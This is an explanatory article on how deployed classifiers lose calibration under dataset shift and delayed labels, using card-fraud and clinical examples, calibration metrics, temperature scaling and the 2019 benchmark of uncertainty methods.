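# How deployed models degrade when data shift and feedback arrives late: the evidence on calibration

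## Dataset shift, calibration and label delay: definitions and measures

Machine-learning models learn from past cases with recorded outcomes to make predictions about new ones, such as whether a card has been stolen or a hospital patient will get worse. Developers usually test a model before release on data much like its training data. After release, the data change as customers buy different things, hospitals admit different patients and criminals try new tricks. Dataset shift is any difference between training and use in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes.

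Most of these models attach a probability to each prediction. A model is calibrated when these probabilities match how often its predictions are right, so that predictions made at 80% are right 80% of the time. Dataset shift can break this match. Detecting the break requires comparing the probabilities with the actual outcomes, called labels, which often arrive days, months or years later. Until then, the model's own probabilities are often the main evidence on whether to trust it.

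### One payment, from score to label

Card fraud detection involves all these parts. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe a system with five layers of control, modelled on the one their industrial partner runs. The payment terminal first checks the PIN, the card's status and the balance. Blocking rules, written by human investigators, then stop obvious frauds. Payments that pass both checks go ahead, and the system adds information about the cardholder's habits to each payment's record, such as average spending and the place of the last purchase. A second set of hand-written rules uses this fuller record to assign risk scores, and a classifier trained on labelled past payments uses it to estimate the probability of fraud. The investigators are the last layer. They phone the cardholders behind the most suspicious payments and record each payment as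 fraudulent or genuine.

Those phone calls produce labels quickly, but only for a few payments. The bank has to wait for the rest. A cardholder may read the monthly statement and dispute a charge. If nobody complains within a set number of days, the bank counts the payment as genuine by default, so some frauds carry the wrong label until a complaint comes in. Most of a day's payments join the training data only after this wait, so even though the bank retrains the classifier every day, it uses mostly old data.

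In this loop, shift occurs between training and scoring, because spending habits and criminal tactics change after the training data end. The label that would correct the bank's action arrives only after a delay.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write x for the input (everything the model sees about a payment) and y for the outcome (fraud or genuine). The joint distribution p(x, y) splits in two ways:

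p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

The three standard kinds of shift differ in which factor moves.

- **Covariate shift:** p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. In August more cardholders pay abroad. A foreign hotel bill is exactly as risky as it was in May, but the model now sees many more of them.
- **Label shift**, or prior probability shift: p(y) changes and p(x | y) stays the same. A leak of card numbers doubles fraud from 2 payments in 1,000 to 4, while each fraud looks like last month's frauds.
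- **Concept shift**, or concept drift: p(y | x) changes. Thieves discover that small supermarket purchases escape notice, and a €15 grocery payment that was almost certainly genuine in March deserves suspicion in June.

Label shift and concept shift overlap because both change p(y | x). By Bayes' rule, a higher fraud rate makes any given suspicious-looking payment more likely to be fraud. Under label shift, fraud still looks the same, so correcting for the new rate is enough, whereas under concept shift the model has to learn something new about what fraud looks like.

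Real card data can mix all three. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019), a study of Belgian card payments from March to May 2015, names both changing purchases and adapting fraudsters as causes of shift. It also notes that fraud researchers mostly diagnose drift only after the error rate has risen, and measuring that rate requires labels.

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, sorts the kinds of shift by how much of each a bank can see without outcomes. Covariate shift is visible in the inputs and label shift is partly visible, but detecting concept shift requires outcomes. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) adds that concept shift can show early if the input distribution p(x) happens to change with it. Fraudsters have an incentive to prevent that, and Solozobov notes that they adapt their methods while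 keeping the statistical profile of legitimate payments.

### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is the probability a model gives to its own prediction. A payment with a fraud score of 0.03 gets the prediction "genuine" with confidence 0.97. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(prediction is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

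Out of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, then, about 80 should be right.

Whether a bank needs calibrated scores depends on how it uses them. In the system of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, investigators check a fixed number of the highest-ranked payments each day, so halving every score would leave their list unchanged. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) describes a bank that approves payments scoring below one threshold, blocks those above a higher one and sends the rest to an analyst. Halving every score there would let some frauds through without review. Calibration also matters when a bank uses scores to calculate expected losses. A €200 payment with a 5% chance of fraud has an expected loss of €10, which justifies a €4 phone call. If the true chance is 1%, the expected loss is only €2, less than the call costs.

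### Expected calibration error

The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). An analyst sorts n predictions into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin m by its number of predictions nₘ:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Take 100 predictions at three levels of confidence.

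| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 45 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 18 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.05, meaning that the model's confidence differs from its accuracy by five percentage points on average. All of the error here is overconfidence, but the formula takes absolute values, so it would give the same figure for a model that was underconfident by the same amounts.

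The ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. Suppose all 50 of the predictions at 0.9 had been right. The model would be underconfident at the top and overconfident lower down, and the three bins would give an ECE of 0.10. With all 100 predictions in one bin, average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.76, and the ECE would be zero. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that binning can hide opposite errors within a bin. Narrower bins reduce this problem, but each holds fewer cases, so chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy.

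*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) catalogues 82 measures and lists seven weaknesses of ECE, two of which matter a good deal for fraud. First, ECE depends on the scale of the probabilities. If a model gives a probability of 0.001 to events that happen with frequency 0.01, it is wrong by a factor of ten, yet the gap is only 0.009. Second, ECE tends to fall as the sample grows, even when the model's calibration stays fixed. A bank that compares ECE on last week's few labels with ECE on last year's many will therefore tend to judge last week's calibration worse than it was.

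When there are more than two possible outcomes, standard ECE is also limited because it measures only the calibration of the top prediction. A diagnostic model that gives influenza 0.7 and meningitis 0.05 can have an excellent ECE while the 0.05 is badly wrong, even though the doctor may need to base the decision to order a test on the meningitis probability. Lane describes two stricter standards. Class-wise calibration requires the probabilities for each class to be calibrated separately, and full multiclass calibration requires the whole list of probabilities to be calibrated jointly.

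### The Brier score, and why calibration is not enough

The Brier score is older and needs no bins. For a yes-or-no outcome, with pᵢ the predicted probability and yᵢ equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not,

Brier score = (1/n) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. With several classes, the sum also runs over the classes, and some writers divide it by the number of classes, so scores from different papers are not always on the same scale.

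If many predictions share the same probability, the score splits exactly into three parts. Let oₖ be the observed frequency in group k and ō the overall frequency:

Brier score = Σₖ (nₖ/n)(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/n)(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The first term, reliability, is the squared counterpart of the calibration gap and should be small. Resolution, the term with the minus sign, measures how far the groups differ from the overall average and should be large. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on the data, so no model can change it.

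In the worked example the event is "the prediction was right", which happened 71 times in 100. Reliability is 0.005, resolution 0.041 and uncertainty 0.206, giving a Brier score of 0.170. If every prediction is instead given a confidence of 0.71, the ECE drops from 0.05 to a perfect zero, but resolution also falls to zero and the Brier score rises to 0.206. The model is now calibrated but useless, because its confidences no longer distinguish safe predictions from doubtful ones. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the true probabilities get the best expected score. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, attribute the problem with ECE to its not being a proper scoring rule.

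The Brier score can be misleading when events are rare. If 2 payments in 1,000 are fraudulent, a model that gives every payment a fraud probability of 0.002 earns a Brier score of about 0.002. That looks excellent, but the model cannot distinguish fraudulent payments from legitimate ones. The score needs to be compared with the uncertainty term, which here is also about 0.002. Lane also cautions that splitting the score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty is much less useful for modern classifiers, because their scores are nearly all different. Each prediction then forms its own group, and the reliability term equals the whole score. Analysts can recover the split by binning the predictions, but this reintroduces the problems of binning.

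### Temperature scaling

Developers can adjust a finished model's probabilities with held-out labelled data, a step known as post-hoc calibration. The most popular method for neural networks is temperature scaling. A network first computes a raw score z for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by a single positive number T beforehand:

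adjusted probabilities = softmax(z / T), where softmax(z / T)ₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A larger T pulls them towards each other. In a two-class model, for example, T = 2 turns a confidence of 0.90 into 0.75. The order of the classes stays the same, so the predictions and the accuracy do not change. Developers choose T by minimising the cross-entropy (the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class) on labelled cases that the network did not train on.

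Guo and colleagues made the method famous. They found that the large image networks of the day were far more confident than they were accurate, and that fitting one number, the temperature, corrected most of the error. For a 110-layer network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes, ECE fell from 16.53% to 1.26%. A more flexible method, which fits a matrix, raised the same network's ECE to 25.49% because it overfitted the small validation set. Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of temperature for calibration, but *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the idea to a statistical test that David Cox published in 1958. Scikit-learn, a widely used software library, now includes temperature scaling.

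A single value of T cannot correct some predictions while leaving others unchanged. In the worked example, the predictions at 0.7 were overconfident and those at 0.9 were right, but any T that lowers the first also lowers the second. Mattei and Loureiro also point out that if the model makes no mistakes on the calibration data, the best-fitting T shrinks towards zero and pushes every confidence towards 100%. This is a practical risk with rare outcomes. If 2 in 1,000 payments are fraudulent, a random sample of 300 has a better than even chance of containing no fraud, and a model that calls every payment genuine would make no mistakes on it. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping T at 1 or above, so that the adjustment can never raise confidence.

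Guo and colleagues also assumed that the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution. That assumption is doubtful in a deployed system, and Ovadia and colleagues found that good calibration on validation data does not guarantee good calibration on shifted data. Refitting T on recent cases would help, but it requires labels, which recent cases lack.

### Label delay and the blind period

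Label delay is the time between a prediction and the arrival of the outcome that shows whether it was right. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, let the delay vary from case to case, so the label for a prediction made at time t arrives at t + Δₜ. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assume the same delay for all payments, seven days in their illustration, but acknowledge that real disputes can take more or less time.

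Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured the delay in a working fraud system. The operators had blocked only 1% of the compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud on the card, and 30% within a day. They took a week to ten days to block a large majority. Some frauds came to light only when cardholders reported them, sometimes weeks afterwards. The outer limit is longer. ServiceNow's *Reason codes supported in Dispute Rules Content Pack for Visa* lists 120 calendar days for disputing a payment as fraud. Solozobov reports that payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before evaluating a fraud model.

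Labels take longer to arrive in other fields. Lenders commonly treat a loan as defaulted once a payment is 90 days overdue, so by that rule no default can appear in a loan's first three months, and many appear much later. Solozobov puts the delay at months to years for insurance claims and clinical predictions, where the outcome may be a disease that takes years to develop. Regulated firms face a further delay because a corrected model must pass quality checks before it goes live.

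The blind period is the time during which decisions have been made but their outcomes are not yet known. It continues for as long as the model is in use, because new decisions replace those whose labels arrive. A bank that handles 10,000 payments a day and waits 30 days for labels always has about 300,000 recent decisions it cannot yet evaluate.

Deng proves that the bank cannot work out its current error rate from everything else it knows without an assumption about change. Consider two cases, one in which none of the payments that the bank approved automatically today is fraudulent and one in which all of them are. Every input, every score and every label that has arrived so far could be the same in both cases, so no calculation on the bank's records can guarantee a limit on today's fraud rate. Nobody would take the second case seriously, but ruling it out already assumes something about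 how fast fraud can change. Deng's method requires the bank to declare that assumption in advance, as a maximum rate of change. If the bank allows for risk to rise by 0.1 percentage points a week and its labelled evidence is on average four weeks old, it must add 0.4 percentage points to its estimate of the risk before deciding whether to keep approving payments automatically.

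## Why calibration fails when the data change

A model computes its confidence from the input alone, so the same payment always gets the same score. How often the model is right at that score depends on which inputs receive it and what outcomes follow. Each kind of shift can change this frequency without changing the score that any given input receives.

### Covariate shift: a new mix at the same confidence

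Take all the payments that a fraud model calls genuine with confidence 0.8. Half are purchases at home (group A), where the model is right 90% of the time. The other half are purchases abroad (group B), where it is right 70% of the time. Together they give

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.80

so the model is calibrated at this level. In the holiday season the mix becomes 10% A and 90% B:

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.72

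Accuracy has fallen to 72%, but confidence is still 80%. This is covariate shift because no single payment has become riskier. The model was always too confident about purchases abroad and not confident enough about purchases at home, but the two errors balanced out in the old mix. A shift the other way, to 90% home purchases, would raise accuracy to 88% and leave the model underconfident.

Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove that under covariate shift, outcome frequencies stay the same at every confidence level if and only if, at each level, the average true probability of the outcome is the same for the old inputs and the new ones. In the payment example, the averages are 0.80 and 0.72, so the condition fails.

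This condition is weaker than requiring the inputs to stay the same. Dong and colleagues construct a case in which the input is a single number drawn from a bell curve whose centre moves from −0.5 to +0.5. The model's score and the true probability both depend only on the input's distance from zero. Inputs with the same score, such as −1 and +1, therefore have the same true probability, and changing how common each one is does not affect calibration. The model is badly calibrated, with a score of 0.75 where the true probability is 0.5, but the shift does not make it worse. The condition is hard to check in practice because the true probabilities are unknown. Dong and colleagues estimate them with an extra output layer trained on the old data, and these estimates are likely to be weakest where old data are scarce.

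A model is vulnerable, then, when inputs with the same confidence have different true probabilities. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, estimate the size of this variation, known as the grouping loss. For the Brier score it is the variance of the true probabilities at each confidence level, and it forms one part of the total:

expected Brier score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

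The irreducible loss is the loss from randomness that would remain if every input got its true probability. In the payment example, the half-and-half mix has a calibration loss of 0 and a grouping loss of 0.01. After the shift, the calibration loss is 0.0064 and the grouping loss is 0.0036. The total is still 0.01, so the shift has only turned some of the error that a calibration test cannot detect into error that it could detect with labels.

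Post-hoc calibration cannot remove the grouping loss, because it maps each score to a new score and so gives both groups at 0.8 the same new value. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested 15 image networks on paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the objects in their training photographs. Most showed substantial grouping loss on these renditions, even after recalibration, but little or none on ordinary photographs.

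That second result is less reassuring than it looks, because the method gives only a lower bound and because the grouping loss weights each group by its frequency in the old data. Suppose group B makes up 1% of the cases at confidence 0.8, and the model is right on only 30% of group B's cases. If it is right on 80.5% of the rest, the model is still calibrated at this level, and the grouping loss is only 0.0025. If B then grows to half of the cases at this level, accuracy there falls to 55%.

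When the old data contain enough cases from both groups, an analyst can predict how much calibration will worsen without new labels. Weighting each old A case by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each B case by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 reproduces the 72%. Real inputs have far more than two values, which makes the weights hard to estimate. Dong and colleagues also note that the method becomes unstable when the weights are large.

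### Label shift: correcting the odds

For label shift, Bayes' rule supplies the correction directly. It is simplest in odds, p/(1 − p). For a yes-or-no outcome,

odds of y = 1 given x = [p(x | y = 1) / p(x | y = 0)] × base-rate odds

Label shift leaves the bracket unchanged by definition, so only the last factor moves:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

Suppose the share of a clinic's patients with some disease rises from 20% to 35%. The base-rate odds rise from 0.25 to 0.538, a factor of 2.15. A prediction of 0.50 has odds of 1. Multiplying these by 2.15 gives a corrected probability of 2.15/3.15 = 0.68.

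As a result, the model is underconfident when it predicts disease and overconfident when it predicts health. A predicted disease probability of 0.80 should now be 0.90. A prediction of 0.20 should now be 0.35, so the model is 80% confident that such patients are healthy but is right only 65% of the time.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the formula for any number of classes, which multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new base rate to its old one, then rescales the results to add up to one. They begin with medical studies, which often recruit equal numbers of sick and healthy people, so a model trained on such a study has a base rate of 50% built into it. If doctors use it in a population where 1% have the disease, a prediction of 0.90 should become 0.08. The shift can also reduce accuracy.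 In an artificial test, Saerens and colleagues trained a network on two equally common classes and applied it to data in which one class made up 10%. It was right 90.1% of the time without correction and 94.0% after correction with the true base rates.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, prove that the correction also works for the outcome frequencies in each confidence bin, so an analyst can use it even if the model's individual probabilities are wrong. They also show that the error in the corrected frequencies is at most 2κ times the error in the old ones, plus a term for mistakes in the base rates. Here κ is the largest ratio of new to old base rate divided by the smallest. When the disease rises from 20% to 35%, κ is 2.15. For the model trained on a study where half the people were sick and used where 1%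 are, κ is 99, so the bound guarantees almost nothing, although the actual error may be smaller.

All of this requires knowing the new base rate. Under label shift, analysts can estimate it from unlabelled inputs, though *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that overconfident classifiers must be calibrated first.

### Concept shift: no trace in the inputs

Concept shift can occur without any change in the distribution of inputs, p(x). If p(x) stays the same but every yes-or-no outcome reverses, a model that was right 80% of the time is now right 20% of the time, with the same scores. No test on inputs and scores can distinguish the two situations, as in Deng's proof about automatic approvals. The same argument covers smaller and more realistic changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas call meaningful reasoning about uncertainty on new data "hopeless" without some information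 about the type of shift.

The inputs often change too, but different kinds of shift can change them in the same way. Suppose the clinic records a single symptom, and 20% of its patients have the disease. The symptom appears in 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it, so a patient with the symptom has a 50% chance of having the disease. One month, the share of patients with the symptom rises from 32% to 41%. Three explanations fit this rise equally well.

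| What happened | Kind of shift | Chance of disease, given the symptom |
|---|---|---|
| More people with the symptom decided to come in | Covariate | 0.50 |
| The disease spread to 35% of patients | Label | 0.68 |
| A harmless infection began to cause the same symptom | Concept | 0.39 |

Until the diagnoses arrive, the clinic's records are the same in all three cases. If the clinic assumes label shift but the infection caused the change, the correction moves its prediction from 0.50 to 0.68, further from the true probability of 0.39.

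### High confidence far from the training data

A classifier should give low confidence when an input resembles nothing in its training data. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove that a large family of neural networks gives high confidence on such inputs instead.

These networks use the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, every class's raw score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Take almost any input x and multiply it by a growing number α. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the path eventually enters one of them and never leaves. From then on the score of class k is

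zₖ = α · (vₖ · x) + aₖ

with vₖ and aₖ fixed. The class with the largest vₖ · x takes the lead, and its lead grows in proportion to α. The softmax function turns this growing lead into a confidence that approaches 100%. With two classes, a lead of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88, and a lead of 20 gives 0.999999998. There need be no training example anywhere near these inputs.

The proof requires that no two classes have the same vₖ within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak requirement, and that the inputs can grow without limit. Payment amounts nearly meet the second condition, but pixel values do not because brightness has a maximum. The theorem does not cover transformers, the networks behind most language models, because their attention layers are not piecewise linear.

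Hein and colleagues trained a network on small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Its average confidence was 95% on test photographs of the same kinds and 80% on photographs of house numbers, where every answer it could give was wrong. Assigning equal probability to the ten classes would have given a confidence of 10%. They also multiplied the pixel values in images of random noise until the network's confidence reached 99.9%, then forced the values back into the valid range. The network's confidence stayed above 95% for nearly all of these images.

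Some classifiers do become less confident far from their training data. In a radial basis function network, each class score is a sum of terms that peak at the training examples and fade with distance. Far from the data, all the scores approach zero, and Hein and colleagues prove that the classes then get nearly equal probabilities. They also trained ReLU networks to give equal probabilities on noise, which lowered average confidence on house numbers from 80% to 26%. But confidence stayed at 76% on photographs much closer to the training images, and multiplying noise images by a large enough number still raised confidence to 99.9%.

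### Why a fixed temperature fails

Temperature scaling uses the same T for every input, so a familiar input and an unfamiliar one with the same scores get the same confidence. It also doesn't stop ReLU networks from becoming overconfident far from the training data. Setting T = 2 halves the gap between the top class's score and the others, so an input must be roughly twice as far away to get the same confidence, but confidence still approaches 100% as the distance grows.

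In the payment example, T = 1.47 would lower the confidence from 0.80 to 0.72, which matches the new average accuracy. Fitting T on the old data could not have produced this value, because the model was already calibrated on that data and needed no correction at this confidence level. Even with the right T, purchases at home would get a confidence of 0.72, although the model is right on 90% of them.

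Under label shift, no single temperature corrects every prediction. A prediction of 0.50 means the two classes have equal scores, and dividing both scores by the temperature keeps them equal. The prediction therefore stays at 0.50 when it should be 0.68.

A single temperature is enough when shift affects every item equally. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (Bahi, 2026) shows this for a simplified graph neural network, a model that classifies items using data about the items they are linked to. With two classes, a prediction with score t has confidence σ(t) and accuracy σ(κt), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) and κ here measures how well the scores match the evidence. Calibration on the old data makes κ equal to 1. If shift then changes κ by the same amount for every item, a temperature of T = 1/κ restores calibration exactly, and separate temperatures for separate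 items cannot improve on it. One temperature is not enough if some items shift more than others.

Bahi also tested five real datasets with added noise. A temperature fitted with labels from the shifted data brought the ECE down to 2.4% or less on all of them, while one fitted on the old data left it as high as 20.6%. A single temperature was therefore enough to correct calibration in these tests, but the value fitted on the old data was wrong for the shifted data.

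### Why the usual error is overconfidence

In experiments, shift commonly makes models overconfident, but the results above don't imply that it must. The payment mix can move either way, and label shift produces overconfidence and underconfidence at once.

Bahi's model shows one way this happens. Suppose two classes are equally common and their scores are normally distributed around +m and −m, each with variance s². By Bayes' rule, the true log-odds at score t are κt, where κ = 2m/s². With m = 2 and s² = 4, κ is 1 and the model is calibrated. If input noise then doubles the variance without moving the means, κ falls to 0.5. The model still assigns a confidence of 0.88 to a score of 2, but it is right in only 73% of such cases. Overall accuracy falls from 84% to 76%, while average confidence rises from 84% to about 86% because the noise produces more extreme scores.

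Within this model, Bahi proves that added noise always causes overconfidence. Bahi classes added noise as covariate shift, but it also changes p(y | x), because a blurred measurement is weaker evidence than a sharp one. Other shifts can cause underconfidence. For example, a network might be calibrated on data where 80% of links join items of the same class, with signal and noise equally strong. If that share falls to 60%, κ drops to 0.28 and the network is badly overconfident. If it rises to 90%, κ is 1.6 and the network is underconfident, because the classes are easier to tell apart.

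The general tendency therefore also depends on new data usually being harder for a model than old data. This is plausible, since developers fit the model to the old data, but no theorem guarantees it. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) observed that shift generally raised confidence relative to accuracy in all six image architectures they tested. Three were recent designs that were underconfident to begin with, and shift can improve the calibration of such models.

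Suppose a model has an average confidence of 75% and an accuracy of 85%. If shift lowers its confidence to 73% and its accuracy to 76%, the gap shrinks from ten percentage points to three, even though the model makes more mistakes. Correcting the original underconfidence could then make calibration worse on the new data. A temperature below 1 that raises average confidence to 85% on the old data might leave it at 83% on the new data, seven points above the model's accuracy. Hekler and colleagues found that under severe shift, some recalibrated models had a larger expected calibration error than the same models without recalibration.

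Even when the average gap between confidence and accuracy is small, confidence can become a worse guide to which predictions to trust. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested classifiers that decline to answer when their confidence is low on corrupted photographs and on cancer images from a different hospital system. As the shift grew more severe, their accuracy on the cases they answered fell further below the best achievable, because low confidence no longer identified the hard cases.

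## The 2019 benchmark of uncertainty under shift

Theory explains why shift can break calibration, but not how badly in practice or which methods hold up best. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues at Google ran the first large comparison. They trained image, text and advertising models with seven methods, then moved the test data step by step away from the training data. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still call it the canonical demonstration that ensembles degrade most gracefully under shift.

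### The data and the shifts

In the simplest test, Ovadia and colleagues rotated handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset or slid them sideways by increasing amounts. For CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes), they applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and pixel noise, at five intensities. This gave 80 corrupted copies of each test set.

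A small text network learned to sort newsgroup messages into ten topics and was then tested on messages about ten other topics and on sentences from an unrelated collection. None of the ten topics it had learned was right for these new texts, so the test was whether its confidence fell.

The advertising data came from the company Criteo. Each of the 37 million records holds 13 numbers, 26 category values and a label for whether the user clicked. Ovadia and colleagues gave each category value a set probability of being replaced by a random one, and raised that probability in steps. They describe this as a coarse simulation of live systems, where category values appear and disappear over time.

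All training and tuning used unshifted data. The labels of the shifted data served only for scoring.

### How the methods produce uncertainty

The plain network reports its softmax probability, and temperature scaling adjusts that probability with a T fitted on unshifted validation data. The other five methods average the predictions of M different sets of weights w:

p(y | x) = (1/M) · Σₘ p(y | x, wₘ)

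The methods differ in where the sets of weights come from. In a deep ensemble, developers train several networks separately. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained every network on the full data and varied only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Training each network on a random resample, as is common with other ensembles, made their results worse, perhaps because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. They recommended five networks, while Ovadia and colleagues used ten.

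Dropout produces varied predictions from a single network. It began as a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step, and developers normally disable it after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed that leaving dropout on at prediction time and averaging many runs approximates Bayesian inference, which weights every possible network by how well the data and prior assumptions support it. Ovadia and colleagues averaged 128 runs for each photograph.

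Variational inference approximates the same Bayesian average more directly. In the version from *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015), each weight is a probability distribution instead of a fixed number. Training looks for the distribution q over all the weights that minimises

λ · (average loss of networks drawn from q) + KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term rewards fitting the data, and λ is usually set to the number of training examples. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises differences between q and the prior, the distribution assumed before training. To make a prediction, the program draws many sets of weights from q and averages the resulting predictions.

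The two last-layer variants apply dropout or variational inference only to the network's final layer. They need little extra compute because the rest of the network runs just once per input.

Averaging the networks' probabilities helps when their predictions differ. Suppose five networks each predict "cat" or "dog" with confidence 0.95. On a familiar photograph all five predict "cat", and the average for "cat" is 0.95. On a blurred photograph three predict "cat" and two predict "dog", so the average for "cat" is (3 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.05)/5 = 0.59. A single network would give 0.95 both times, and temperature scaling would still give both photographs the same confidence. But if all five make the same mistake, the average is as overconfident as each network.

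### Results on corrupted photographs

For each method, half of the corrupted test sets had an ECE above the median shown here, and a quarter had one above the 75th percentile.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
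| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | not tested | not tested |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |

Calibration worsened with shift under every method. Temperature scaling helped on both datasets, but it helped less as the corruption grew. On CIFAR-10, its ECE was lower than the ensemble's at the 25th percentile (0.022 versus 0.031) but higher at the 75th (0.180 versus 0.110). Even the ensemble, the best method, gave only partial protection, since an error of 11 percentage points is still large.

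Dropout's median ECE on CIFAR-10 was slightly lower than the ensemble's, but its median Brier score was worse, at 0.349 against 0.299. Brier scores in this study sum the errors over all classes, so they range from 0 to 2. On ImageNet, dropout's median ECE was less than half the plain network's, but its median Brier score was worse, at 0.754 against 0.733. Dropout's confidence matched its accuracy better on average, but its predictions were less informative. The ensemble had the best Brier score on both datasets.

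On CIFAR-10 the last-layer variants were no better calibrated than the plain network. All their samples share the earlier layers, so if those layers represent a corrupted image badly, every sample is computed from the same bad representation.

### Why separately trained networks disagree

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) suggest in *Deep Ensembles* that the ensemble succeeds because networks trained from different starting points are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. Dropout and sampling around one trained network instead produce variations on a single solution.

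Fort and colleagues measured the disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all the networks give the same probabilities. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on photographs of house numbers. The divergence was 0.384 between separately trained networks and 0.034 between networks drawn from bell curves around one network's weights. The gap between the two approaches was wider on corrupted photographs than on clean ones. The bell curves came from the last steps of ordinary training and are only a stand-in for variational inference, but both methods sample around one solution.

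A reviewer of the paper by Ovadia and colleagues suggested a simpler explanation, that ensembles might do better because they have more parameters. Ovadia and colleagues tested this by doubling the number of filters in the plain and dropout networks, and found no improvement in accuracy or calibration under medium or strong shift. This result fits the explanation that disagreement matters more than size, but it is not conclusive, because doubling the filters gives a network only roughly four times as many weights, while an ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many.

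An ensemble of ten networks takes ten times as much computation and storage as a single network. Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit, with small further gains up to 50. Dropout requires storing only one network, but running it many times for each prediction.

### Criteo: when temperature scaling made things worse

| Method | Brier score, median | Brier score, 75th percentile | ECE, median |
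|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.385 | 0.409 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.391 | 0.416 | 0.113 |
| Dropout | 0.373 | 0.393 | 0.085 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.366 | 0.395 | 0.100 |
| Variational inference | 0.512 | 0.512 | 0.254 |

On the advertising data, temperature scaling did worse than no correction on both measures, probably because the fitted temperature was below 1. Such a temperature suits a model that is slightly underconfident on the validation data. But most of the rise in Brier score under shift came from worse calibration, and the plain network was making confident mistakes. A temperature below 1 would have made those mistakes more confident, whereas one above 1 would have made them less so.

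In a January 2020 summary, Jasper Snoek and Zachary Nado, who co-wrote the study, said that temperature scaling "often made things worse on shifted data". The results in the study's tables are less negative, since temperature scaling beat the plain network at every quartile on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Even on Criteo, the differences between methods are small compared with the effect of the shift. About a quarter of the records are clicks, so a model that gave every ad a 25% chance of a click would have a Brier score of about 0.38. The plain and temperature-scaled networks did no better than that at the median shift, and no method did better at the 75th percentile.

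On this dataset, the ensemble's ECE was about the same as the plain network's, and dropout had a better Brier score than the ensemble once the chance of replacing each category value passed 60%.

The ensemble did better on text. It was the only method whose uncertainty was consistently higher on messages about unfamiliar topics, while the last-layer variants made more confident errors than the plain network. Ovadia and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise ten classes of bacteria from their DNA, then tested them on a mixture of those ten and 60 others. The ensemble again did best, but even its predictions at 90% confidence or higher were right less than 65% of the time.

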